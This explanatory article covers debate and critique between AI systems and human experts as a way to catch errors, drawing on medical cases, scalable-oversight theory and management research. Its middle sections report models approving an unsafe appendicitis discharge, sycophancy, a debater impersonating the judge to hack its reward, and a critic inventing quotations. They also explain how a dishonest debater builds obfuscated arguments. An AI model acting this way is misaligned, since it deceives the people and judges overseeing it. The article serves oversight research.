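# Debate and Dialectical Exchange Between AI and Human Experts as a Way to Catch Errors

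## What it means for an AI and an expert to argue over a decision

Debate, or dialectical exchange, between an AI and a human expert is a way to catch mistakes in a decision. One party puts forward a judgement, another challenges it, and someone decides after considering the arguments. The AI is usually a large language model (LLM), a system trained on text that answers and argues in ordinary language. Research on the subject comes from two fields. Medical researchers have built programs that critique doctors' plans since the 1980s. In AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from causing harm, researchers proposed in 2018 that two AIs debate each other before a human judge. The most direct trials with experts come from medicine, where an unchallenged judgement can do serious harm.

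*Anchoring Bias With Critical Implications* (Etchells, 2015) describes one such judgement. A 61-year-old man with a history of stroke saw his primary care doctor after a month of burning pain and numbness in his left foot. The doctor found the pulses intact, attributed the pain to peripheral neuropathy (damage to the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord) and referred him to a podiatrist. Over two months the man made six more visits, four to the doctor and two to urgent care. Each time the clinicians repeated the diagnosis and the referral, and nobody recorded a full examination of the leg. By the time he reached the emergency department, his lower leg was dusky and had no palpable pulse. A scan showed that a main artery in the thigh was completely blocked. Surgeons bypassed the blockage, but infections followed and he lost the leg above the knee.

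An opponent could have challenged the diagnosis without knowing the right one. They could have asked, as Etchells suggests, whether the other foot hurt too, because neuropathy usually affects both sides. They could also have cited a base rate: in groups of primary care patients with foot pain, 15% had poor arterial blood supply, too many to leave that possibility off the list. Etchells also typed the man's symptoms into a commercial diagnosis program. Its top five suggestions included a disease of the blood vessels, which might have made the doctor consider the arteries, but they also included diabetic neuropathy, which was close to what the doctor already believed. A doctor given a list still has to notice which entry casts doubt on the working diagnosis, whereas an opponent would point it out.

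In medicine, premature closure means accepting a diagnosis before fully verifying it. *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong* (Newman-Toker, 2013) quotes the saying, "When the diagnosis is made, the thinking stops." Anchoring means letting the first opinion seen influence later judgement. The paper describes a man whose doctors provisionally diagnosed an inflammation of the brain's blood vessels. He felt better on steroids, and over the following months his doctors stopped calling the diagnosis provisional in their notes and stopped thinking of it that way, although repeated scans showed the lesions growing. He had a brain tumour, and steroids also ease the symptoms of brain tumours.

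The anchor can also be someone else's opinion. PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, summarises a study of emergency patients with heart failure who arrived short of breath. When the triage note mentioned the heart failure, doctors were slower or less likely to test for a blood clot in the lung. An AI's answer on the screen could easily have the same effect, so it matters a good deal whether the doctor or the AI gives an opinion first.

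### Who proposes, who objects, who decides

*Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviews 113 papers on LLMs in human decision-making and sorts the models' roles into 17 types, several of which are forms of argument. In a "second opinion", the model judges the same case as the human, with or without access to the human's view. A "counterargument" generally requires the human to record a decision first, so that the model has something to argue against. A "consensus generator" combines several opinions into one. Most designs for catching errors fit one of four arrangements.

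| Arrangement | Who proposes | Who objects | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate before a human judge | Two AIs, defending opposing answers | Each AI, against the other | The human judge |
| Critiquing | The expert | The AI | The expert |
| Separate judgements, then discussion | The expert and the AI, independently | Either one, once both answers are on record | Usually the expert |
| AIs arguing among themselves | One or more AIs | Other AIs | An AI, or a rule such as a majority vote |

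In a debate about the man with the painful foot, one AI would argue for neuropathy and another for arterial disease while the doctor listened and chose. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes the human in this set-up as a passive judge, which is fair, since the doctor makes no argument. Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge questions it. An expert who questions one chatbot is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, except that nobody has told the chatbot which answer to argue for.

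In critiquing, the AI would comment on the doctor's own entry, "neuropathy, refer to podiatry", instead of issuing its own recommendation. With separate judgements, the doctor and the AI would each write down a diagnosis before seeing the other's, and talk only afterwards. Trainee general practitioners in Germany described already doing a loose version of this in interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*. They said they typically work out their own view first and then use an LLM to verify or challenge it. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Where AIs argue among themselves, the doctor would receive a conclusion, perhaps with the arguments attached, or would have no part in the decision.

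### Errors on both sides

The exchange is meant to catch both the expert's errors and the AI's. *AI-assisted human clinical reasoning in the ICU* (El Gharib, Jundi and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how an AI might catch an expert's errors. It describes a cancer patient with headache and confusion whom one hospital had treated for a urinary infection and sent home. She had a *Listeria* infection, which doctors found in her blood and spinal fluid. Working from the admission notes, the LLM GPT-4 recommended an immediate lumbar puncture and broad antimicrobial treatment, which she actually received 48 hours late. This is a single case, examined after the diagnosis was known, so it shows that a model can raise the right point but not how often it would raise wrong ones.

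AI systems also anchor on early information. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six LLMs, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on conversations between a triage nurse and a patient. The models saw each conversation a piece at a time and graded its urgency from 1 to 5. Their grades depended mostly on the first four turns, where the patient states the main complaint, and deleting later turns barely changed them. In another test, on 50 simulated conversations, the models and three expert clinicians could choose when to commit to a grade. The clinicians waited longer, and all three scored above 0.88 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, while the best model scored 0.295. *CLIMB* (2026), which tests models on patients who have two conditions at once, found a similar effect in GPT-5.6. The model identified the condition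 whose findings came first in the consultation about twice as often as the other one.

Models also show premature closure. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from medical exam questions and told five models that they could abstain. On questions in the style of the US licensing exam, the models still picked an answer 55% to 81% of the time. One of the study's open-ended queries described a five-year-old with classic signs of appendicitis and told the model to write discharge notes with oral antibiotics. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused, but Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 went along with the discharge. They sometimes did so while naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis, which is more worrying for anyone who wants an AI critic, because a model can evidently have the decisive objection and not raise it.

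Arguing can expose these errors only if neither side simply gives way, and both tend to. Humans are prone to automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without checking it enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experimenters had planted errors in 12 of 40 test cases, far more than a system in clinical use would make, so the size of the drop does not carry over to real clinics. Still, even the very experienced readers were clearly not immune. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) notes that AI is turning clinicians from decision-makers into reviewers of machine output,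 and that people are not always good reviewers. They watch a system less closely the more reliable it is.

Sánchez hypothesizes that diagnoses are particularly hard to review because checking a fluent diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one, whereas a radiologist can check a flagged spot on an image by looking at it. If that is right, a good objection should point to something as easy to check as the flagged spot, such as whether the other foot hurts, which takes seconds to settle.

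The corresponding weakness in an AI is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with its user whether or not the user is right. Researchers measure it by adding a false belief to a question and seeing whether the answer changes. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) reports this test on five models before and after they were trained to sound friendlier. False beliefs raised the error rates of both versions, and when a question included one, the friendlier versions' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'.

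A doctor's opinion can also sway an AI's answer. Chappidi and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, 100 borderline radiology reports and told it in one run that a doctor had found a clot in the lung, and in another that the doctor had found none. On six of the reports, it agreed with the doctor both times. That is a small share, and this was one older model, but on those six reports its agreement was worthless as a second opinion, and a doctor would have had no way to tell.

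Both weaknesses can show up in the same conversation. The clinicians interviewed for *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* first wrote a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the patient's findings, and then consulted AMIE, a diagnostic model. They tended to stay anchored on their own list. Several also noticed that their follow-up questions could lead AMIE to conclusions that the evidence did not support.

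### The supervision problem

AI safety researchers want procedures of this kind because people will have to supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check, a problem known as scalable oversight. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), an oversight method has to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning under review. That is possible in principle because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives the example of a logical formula. Finding values that make it true may take an enormous amount of computation, but anyone can verify the values once they have them. Most important questions have no such proof, and debate is one proposed substitute, in which two AIs narrow a hard question down to a disagreement small enough for a person to settle. So far this is mostly research,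 and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production. Much of the theory also treats the human judge's decisions as the standard of correctness, whereas a doctor can carry out a check badly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* therefore counts separately how often a check passes a false claim and how often the human performs the check incorrectly.

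### Counting corrections and corruptions

An argument can turn a wrong judgement right, and it can also talk somebody out of a right one. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, sets out the bookkeeping for chains of AI calls, and it works equally well for people. Let *a* be the initial accuracy, the share of judgements that are right before the exchange. Let *c* be the correction rate, the share of initially wrong judgements that the exchange turns right, and *k* the corruption rate, the share of initially right judgements that it turns wrong. Wrong judgements make up 1 − *a* of the total and right ones make up *a*, so

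change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*.

This is an identity and involves no assumptions about psychology. Using it requires a record of the judgement before the exchange. In critiquing and in separate judgements, that is the expert's first answer, and in a debate it is what the judge would have said before hearing the AIs.

Suppose, for illustration, that an exchange corrects 40% of wrong judgements and makes 5% of correct ones wrong, and that two groups of doctors each use it on 2,000 cases.

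| | Initial accuracy 0.75 | Initial accuracy 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Initially wrong | 500 | 100 |
| Corrected (*c* = 0.40) | 200 | 40 |
| Initially right | 1,500 | 1,900 |
| Corrupted (*k* = 0.05) | 75 | 95 |
| Net change in correct judgements | +125 | −55 |
| Change in accuracy | +6.25 points | −2.75 points |

The same procedure, at the same two rates, helps the weaker group and harms the stronger one, because strong experts have few errors to correct and many correct judgements to lose. With these rates, the break-even point is *c*/(*c* + *k*), an initial accuracy of about 89%. Reitich shows that to break even, the correction rate must be 3 times the corruption rate at an initial accuracy of 75%, and 19 times at 95%. At 95%, an exchange that corrupts more than about 5.3% of correct judgements does net harm even if it corrects every error.

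So a procedure that helps novices can harm strong experts. The table holds the two rates fixed, but real experts may well be harder to talk out of a correct answer. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-ray examinations, found that accuracy across all participants rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, with a fall of 9.6 points among students. But the errors experts still make may also be harder to correct, which would lower their correction rate.

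The rates of correction and corruption depend on who is advising whom, as one of Reitich's experiments shows. The language model Llama 3.2 attempted 500 arithmetic problems alone, then again with a worked solution to each from a weaker model, Mistral. Seeing Mistral's solutions corrected 32 of Llama's 81 errors but corrupted 114 of its 419 correct answers, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%, with 263 corrections and only 10 corruptions.

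Accuracy before and after a review doesn't show how many errors the review corrected or how many correct answers it spoiled. In an earlier experiment that Reitich reanalyses, GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 maths problems and went from 191 correct to 183. The review could have corrected nothing and spoiled 8 answers, or corrected all 9 errors and spoiled 17.

The formula also gives every judgement equal weight, but some medical judgements matter more than others. If an opponent had persuaded the doctor to look at the arteries of the man with the painful foot, the correction might have saved his leg. The same objection, raised wrongly about another patient, might have led only to an unnecessary scan.

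## The case for debate between two AIs before a human judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge directly. Much training relies on a person recognising a good answer, which fails when the answer has a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI could point out the flaw, but its objection might also be mistaken, so the first AI needs a chance to reply, and so on.

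### The rules of the game

Two AIs receive the same question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge, who may be told, for example, to choose whoever said "the most useful true thing", reads the exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so neither AI has any reason to let the other's mistakes pass. The two AIs, usually copies of one model, play many of these games in training, which reinforces whatever behaviour wins. After training, users can ask for an answer without a debate.

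Alice and Bob choose their own answers, and they may even choose the same one. Many later experiments instead make one debater defend an answer that the experimenters know to be wrong.

The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, and training should push both AIs towards it. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test in each setting and do not prove it. Their paper mentions the zero-sum game without formally analysing it, as *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) notes.

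They illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees this single line of argument rather than a full comparison of the two places, and a debater who abandons it, say by switching to Hawaii, loses. With strong debaters, one line should be good evidence about the arguments the judge doesn't see, because either side would have raised a better objection if it had one.

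The paper's only formal experiment used a small image classifier as the judge. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to the judge. With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels, the true digit won 88.9% of the time if the dishonest debater had to commit to one false digit at the start, and 74.4% of the time if it could switch digits during the debate.

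### Why a weak judge might be enough

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. In this argument, a simple procedure that can carry out only short checks stands in for the human judge. With only one AI, this judge can handle any question whose answer comes with a short proof, such as whether some set of values makes a logical formula true. These problems form the class NP.

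Many questions have no short proof. One is whether the first player can force a win in the board game Go when the number of turns is limited. Showing the judge a strong first move doesn't settle the question, because the player also needs a good answer to every possible reply, then to every reply after that, and the tree of possibilities is far too large to write down. But if two perfect players play the game, whoever could force a win will win, and the judge only has to check that they followed the rules and count the score.

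Irving and colleagues show that with perfect debaters and enough rounds, a judge of this kind can correctly decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computation takes astronomically long. PSPACE includes all of NP, and computer scientists believe it is much larger. No trained AI plays perfectly, so the result is an analogy for real debates, but it suggests that debate can decide questions the judge could not decide alone.

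The same idea works for a long chain of reasoning. Suppose Alice presents a calculation of 1,024 steps, each starting from the result of the one before. Bob says the final result is wrong, and the judge has time to check only one step. Alice states the result after step 512. If Bob accepts it, the error must be in the second half, and if he rejects it, there must be an error in the first half. Alice then states the result at the middle of the disputed half, and so on. Here is how the debate goes if the mistake is at step 700 and Alice repeats the figures from the faulty calculation.

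| Round | Alice gives the result after step | Bob's response | Steps still in dispute | How many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | accepts | 513 to 1,024 | 512 |
| 2 | 768 | rejects | 513 to 768 | 256 |
| 3 | 640 | accepts | 641 to 768 | 128 |
| 4 | 704 | rejects | 641 to 704 | 64 |
| 5 | 672 | accepts | 673 to 704 | 32 |
| 6 | 688 | accepts | 689 to 704 | 16 |
| 7 | 696 | accepts | 697 to 704 | 8 |
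| 8 | 700 | rejects | 697 to 700 | 4 |
| 9 | 698 | accepts | 699 to 700 | 2 |
| 10 | 699 | accepts | 700 | 1 |

After ten rounds the judge checks step 700, finds the mistake, and Bob wins. Alice could not have avoided this by giving different midpoints, because a stretch that starts from a correct result and ends in a wrong one must contain a bad step. If the calculation had been right, Alice could have stated every midpoint truthfully, and the judge would have found the final disputed step correct. Each round halves the disputed stretch, so a calculation of about a million steps would take only 20 rounds.

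A debate over a diagnosis would also be meant to end at something the doctor could check immediately, though few medical arguments have 1,024 steps.

### Flaws that neither side can find

The table is based on the assumption that Bob knows in every round which half contains the error. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests in which people played both the debaters and the judge, with physics problems among the topics. They closed several loopholes by changing the rules. For example, they dealt with ambiguous statements by adding cross-examination, in which a debater can question a saved copy of the opponent that does not know how the debate has gone since. But a dishonest debater could still often construct what they call an obfuscated argument, a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side could locate.

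Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a code-breaking challenge. Quick tests show that it is not prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that it is prime, arguing that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of those statements is false, but anyone who could reliably say which would be able to factor the number. The honest debater can therefore say only that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, because the two arguments look so different, but they found no such giveaway in the physics debates.

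In the 1,024-step example, if Bob knew the result was wrong but had to guess which half contained the error each time, he would reach the bad step in one debate out of 1,024. In the others, the judge would check a correct step and Alice would win. If Alice were honest and her calculation correct, the record would look almost the same, except that the checked step would always be correct instead of nearly always.

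A dishonest debater needs no special insight to construct such an argument. The debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false premises to support almost anything.

Barnes and Christiano point out that an expert can be justifiably 90% confident of an answer without being able to write down an argument that a layperson could check step by step. The confidence may come from experience, as when a doctor senses that a patient is sicker than the test results suggest. An AI that has learned from vast amounts of data could likewise know the right answer but lose the debate because it can't produce such an argument. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an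 argument only if it is short enough for the debaters to search for flaws, or robust enough that a few flaws would not overturn it.

### Three replies

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, consider only arguments that one debater, Alice, can write out in full. The other debater, Bob, reads the whole text and points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find the flaw in an obfuscated argument because checking every step takes him about as much effort as Alice spent writing them. Brown-Cohen et al. prove that the honest side can win with a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. If human judgements are consistent, the number the judge needs stays the same however long the argument is.

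They also prove a version for judgements that vary from person to person. In their example, an AI reviews the research on caffeine and learning, and Alice leaves out one study, predicting that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, human raters look only at that study. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters. This version works only if small shifts in people's judgements would not change the conclusion much, and more sensitive conclusions require more judgements. Writing everything out is the larger burden in both versions. For a big piece of software, Alice would have to explain in detail why every part of the code works.

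*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) aims to deal with obfuscation while leaving most of the argument unwritten. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into a few sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks one sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She splits that sub-claim in turn, and the process repeats until they reach one that a human can judge. Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's error, but loses points if she gets its direction wrong.

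Suppose Alice splits a false claim into four parts, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. Bob gives each part a 75% chance of being true. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's figure is off by 25 percentage points. If Alice does the same at the next level, the error shrinks to about 6 points, and at the level after that it falls below 2. Alice therefore gains very little from obfuscation, because she can't earn a large reward without knowing where Bob is wrong.

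The guarantee for honest debaters assumes that Alice can answer all the sub-claims and that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims make only small changes to the conclusion. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it survives even if a sixth of all the studies have critical flaws. A long argument in which every step must be true is much more fragile, since Bob can cast a little doubt on each step and the doubts add up. When an honest argument is unstable, Alice may lose with a true answer. Bob can still beat false arguments without the stability assumption, so the protocol stays safe but loses some usefulness.

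In the proof, Bob's computation also grows exponentially with the number of parts in each split, so each split must have few parts. The way the first version of the paper defined stability caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who are now coauthors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

The third reply concerns how much human time debate takes. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits (single yes-or-no pieces of information) a judge has to read to decide a debate correctly. Much as in the 2023 protocol, Alice writes down every step of a computation and Bob names a faulty one. For a computation of 1,024 elementary steps, Bob needs 10 bits to name the step. The judge reads those and 3 more for the step's two inputs and claimed output, 13 in total. Doubling the length of the computation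 adds one bit. They estimate that the judge has to read only around 20 bits for a problem whose input is a million bits long.

The judge has to read very little under this theorem, but it assumes debaters with unlimited computation, who can always find the flaw, so it doesn't address obfuscated arguments. Reading a bit is also a much smaller task than making a decision about a sentence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between actual language models would need as few checks.

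### What happens in training

Human judges are too slow and expensive to decide the many thousands of debates that training requires, so most experiments use a weaker AI as the judge. In an early experiment, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), training models to win debates raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training them as consultants, with no opponent, produced no such improvement.

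Researchers hope that debate training will eventually support a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues sketched one in which debate training helps produce an honest AI. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), that argument depends on debate supplying a reward that developers can trust. It also rests on assumptions about whether training converges, whether the AI explores enough alternatives, and whether obfuscated arguments stay under control.

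Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate gives a more accurate reward, but did not train any models. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, the same model acting as critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. For comparison, the strong model argued for its own solution without a critic. In three of the five pairings of strong and weak models, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. It made no significant difference in the other two.

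Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 points, while they rejected correct ones about as often as before. This happened only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objection. In the two pairings that showed no benefit, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken and treated the objection itself as evidence. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, report the same pattern with maths problems added, and conclude that a judge must be above a certain level of capability to benefit.

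They also found that rebuttals made no measurable difference. Nearly all the gain came from the critic's opening objection, which fits poorly with the theory that most of the benefit comes from the back-and-forth. These solutions may have been short enough for the critic to point out the flaw directly in one objection.

Training is a tougher test than labelling because a model in training will exploit any weakness in the judge that earns it reward, which is called reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this at Google DeepMind with competition-style maths problems. Alice wrote a solution, Bob wrote a critique of at most 50 to 150 words, and a weaker model voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and Bob's was the rest. One model played both roles, and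 the judge stayed fixed. The researchers used the true answers only for measurement.

Without Bob, Alice earned more reward but became less accurate. Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With Bob, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed about the same. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the researchers trained Alice on the true answers. The two-point gain is modest, but with Bob, accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of declining. On questions where nobody has the true answers, this stability matters more than the gain, because developers would not know when to stop training.

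Bob's behaviour was less reassuring. In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques kept getting longer and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the debaters. The word limits worked, but they also kept Bob from explaining subtle errors properly. Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions but got more reward when Alice lost, and by late in training it rarely conceded. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob started making up quotations from Alice's solution. A critic that objects to everything would be close to useless to an expert, because its objections would do little to help identify which answers were wrong.

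Another experiment bears directly on the claim that lies are easier to refute than to tell. Bob learned to classify solutions reasonably well when the researchers rewarded it for correct classifications, but it progressed slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Bob could evidently learn to recognise wrong answers, but convincing the judge that they were wrong was much harder.

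Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment at about the same time in 2026, with a worse outcome for the judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections and the reward hacking got worse. They suspect the task was part of the reason. The model could already solve most of the problems, and they think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken it by limiting how long it could reason. Debate training improved the solver in both experiments, but neither produced a critic that an expert could simply trust.

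### What the theory assumes about the human judge

The theorems assume that whoever judges the last step of a debate judges it correctly. The 2018 result replaces the human judge with an algorithm that makes no mistakes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 protocol allows for random disagreement between raters, but they leave open what happens if people consistently get certain questions wrong. A dishonest debater could steer towards those questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Voudouris and colleagues showing that such systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. A jury of people with different blind spots may reduce the risk.

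Irving and colleagues raised several of these doubts themselves. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob's rebuttal may depend on premises that the judge does not accept. The judge also has to follow the unfamiliar rule that a debater wins by refuting one of the opponent's points, even if the others were persuasive. Many decisions, including most diagnoses, combine several pieces of weak evidence, whereas a debate follows one line of argument. One side could state how it weighs the evidence overall and let the other challenge any part, but Irving and colleagues are not sure this would work when the pieces interact in complicated ways.

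The theory is meant for judges who know less than the debaters. A doctor judging a debate about their own patient would be better than a layperson at checking the last step, but would probably also start with a firmer opinion. To notice when a debate is failing, Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's view after each statement. If that view is still swinging towards whoever spoke last when the debate ends, the debate has not settled the question.

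## The case for an AI that criticises the expert's own plan

Critiquing starts from the expert's own plan, whereas in a debate between two AIs the expert judges answers that somebody else proposed. Supporters of critiquing claim that experts will accept comments on their own plan more readily than instructions, and that people decide better when someone opposes their first idea. Business researchers were testing the second claim before doctors had any programs that could critique their plans.

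### Opposition by assignment

A company's plan depends on assumptions that its planners may never have stated. Mason (1969), in *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning*, argued that a good planning method should expose these assumptions, so that managers can reconsider them, and should suggest better ones. Mason's method, dialectical inquiry, sets the plan against a counterplan based on opposing assumptions, and the managers hear the case for each before forming their own view. Mason tried it on a strategic plan at RMK Abrasives and reported that it revealed assumptions.

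Devil's advocacy is simpler, because the critic attacks the plan without having to offer another. The name comes from a Catholic Church office, created in 1587, whose holder argued against each candidate for sainthood. In an experiment by Cosier and Aplin (1980), 32 planners from the charity United Way of America were randomly assigned one of four methods and wrote reports on the same case. Those who used dialectical inquiry generally wrote worse reports than the others. Assessors judged that those who had a devil's advocate proposed a more appropriate degree of risk. Each method had only about eight planners, so these results are weak evidence.

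Larger reviews have found similar results. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the experiments done up to then found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than an expert's plan with no opposition, while the results for dialectical inquiry were less clear. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies in the fifty years after Mason's. Case studies and field studies in organisations supported dialectical inquiry, while experiments favoured devil's advocacy. This difference may be partly due to the participants, since the experiments mostly used students and the field studies used practising managers. But experiments can compare a method with its alternatives under the same conditions, which makes the evidence for devil's advocacy somewhat stronger.

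The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth objected that role-played opposition does not have the same effect as sincere opposition. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) includes Nemeth's account of two experiments. In the first, participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation to award for an injury. They all favoured a low award, under $150,000. The experimenters had scripted every message each participant saw from the other three. In one version, the other three all agreed with the participant. In another, one of them sincerely argued for a high award. In the last, one made the same arguments, but only because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Participants who had faced the sincere dissenter then listed thoughts on both sides of the question. Those who had faced the devil's advocate listed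 more thoughts in favour of their own position, as though the exercise had helped them convince themselves.

In the second experiment of *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tried to make the devil's advocate as convincing as possible. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. In one version, everybody knew that the devil's advocate really believed the assigned argument, but participants still produced no more or better solutions than they did without any opposition. They produced more and better solutions only when nobody had assigned the dissenter to the role.

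Both experiments measured what people thought and proposed on questions with no right answer, so they don't show that a devil's advocate leaves more errors uncorrected. They still suggest a problem for anyone building an AI critic, because an LLM told to oppose a diagnosis is playing a role, and the doctor knows it. Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to a role-player because they can't tell what the person believes and because trying to persuade someone who is acting is pointless.

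An AI critic can partly get around this by pointing to facts, such as whether the other foot hurts, that don't depend on the critic's sincerity. Developers can also build a critic that objects only when it finds a problem, which makes it more like a colleague who disagrees than a devil's advocate. The early medical critics worked this way.

### How ATTENDING worked

ATTENDING was a program that criticised plans for anaesthesia. Its developer, Perry Miller, taught anaesthesiology at Yale and presented the program to other anaesthetists in *Critiquing Anesthetic Management* (1983). *Artificial Intelligence Research in Anesthesia and Intensive Care* (Rennels and Miller, 1988) explains how it worked.

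The doctor first described the patient and the operation by choosing items from menus, then entered a plan the same way. The plan covered any medication before the operation, the drug to put the patient to sleep (induction), the method of inserting a breathing tube (intubation), and the drugs to keep the patient asleep (maintenance).

The program stored the possible plans as a set of networks. Each link stood for an action, such as giving a particular drug, and a path from start to finish made up a complete plan. The highest network contained broad choices, such as general or regional anaesthesia. Lower networks contained the decisions within each choice, down to the individual drug. Since the doctor's plan was one path through the networks, the program could look for alternatives by swapping some of the plan's links.

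Each link had a list of the technique's risks for different kinds of patient. The program first roughly compared the risks of the doctor's route with those of the alternatives, and could then refine the comparison with rules for particular circumstances. It passed the doctor's plan and any alternatives worth discussing to a module that assembled a critique in English from ready-made words and phrases.

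In one example, a man with severe asthma needs an operation and may have a low blood volume. The doctor proposes thiopental to induce anaesthesia. Thiopental could tighten his airways because of the asthma and lower his blood pressure because of the low blood volume. The critique sets out both risks and mentions ketamine as an alternative, explaining that it opens the airways and supports blood pressure. The doctor then chooses which drug to use.

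Miller's *ATTENDING* (1983) contrasts its program, which criticises a doctor's plan, with systems that in effect "attempt to tell a physician what to do". It suggests that doctors may find critiquing more acceptable, and that critiquing may avoid certain social, medical and medicolegal drawbacks. One legal drawback might be that a doctor who departs from a computer's recommendation and then has a bad outcome would have to explain why. A critiquing program leaves the plan to the doctor, although a written warning that the doctor ignored might look just as bad in court.

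The medical reason is more persuasive. Competent anaesthetists often handle the same case differently, and Rennels and Miller expected critiquing to be particularly useful in fields like this. A system that recommends one plan will seem to contradict many acceptable ones, while a system that critiques the doctor's plan can accept any of them. Its comments also follow the doctor's own reasoning, so they should be easier to understand.

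However, this makes a critic harder to build than a system that gives recommendations, which needs to find only one good plan. A critic has to handle any plan a doctor might enter. According to Miller's technical paper, the program has to explore all possible approaches to a patient, weigh their risks and benefits, and explain a potentially complicated analysis in readable prose.

The expected benefits remained mostly untested. Miller (1983), in *Medical Plan-Analysis*, mentions that ATTENDING was being used experimentally to teach trainee anaesthetists. Five years later, Rennels and Miller still described it as a research prototype not in clinical use.

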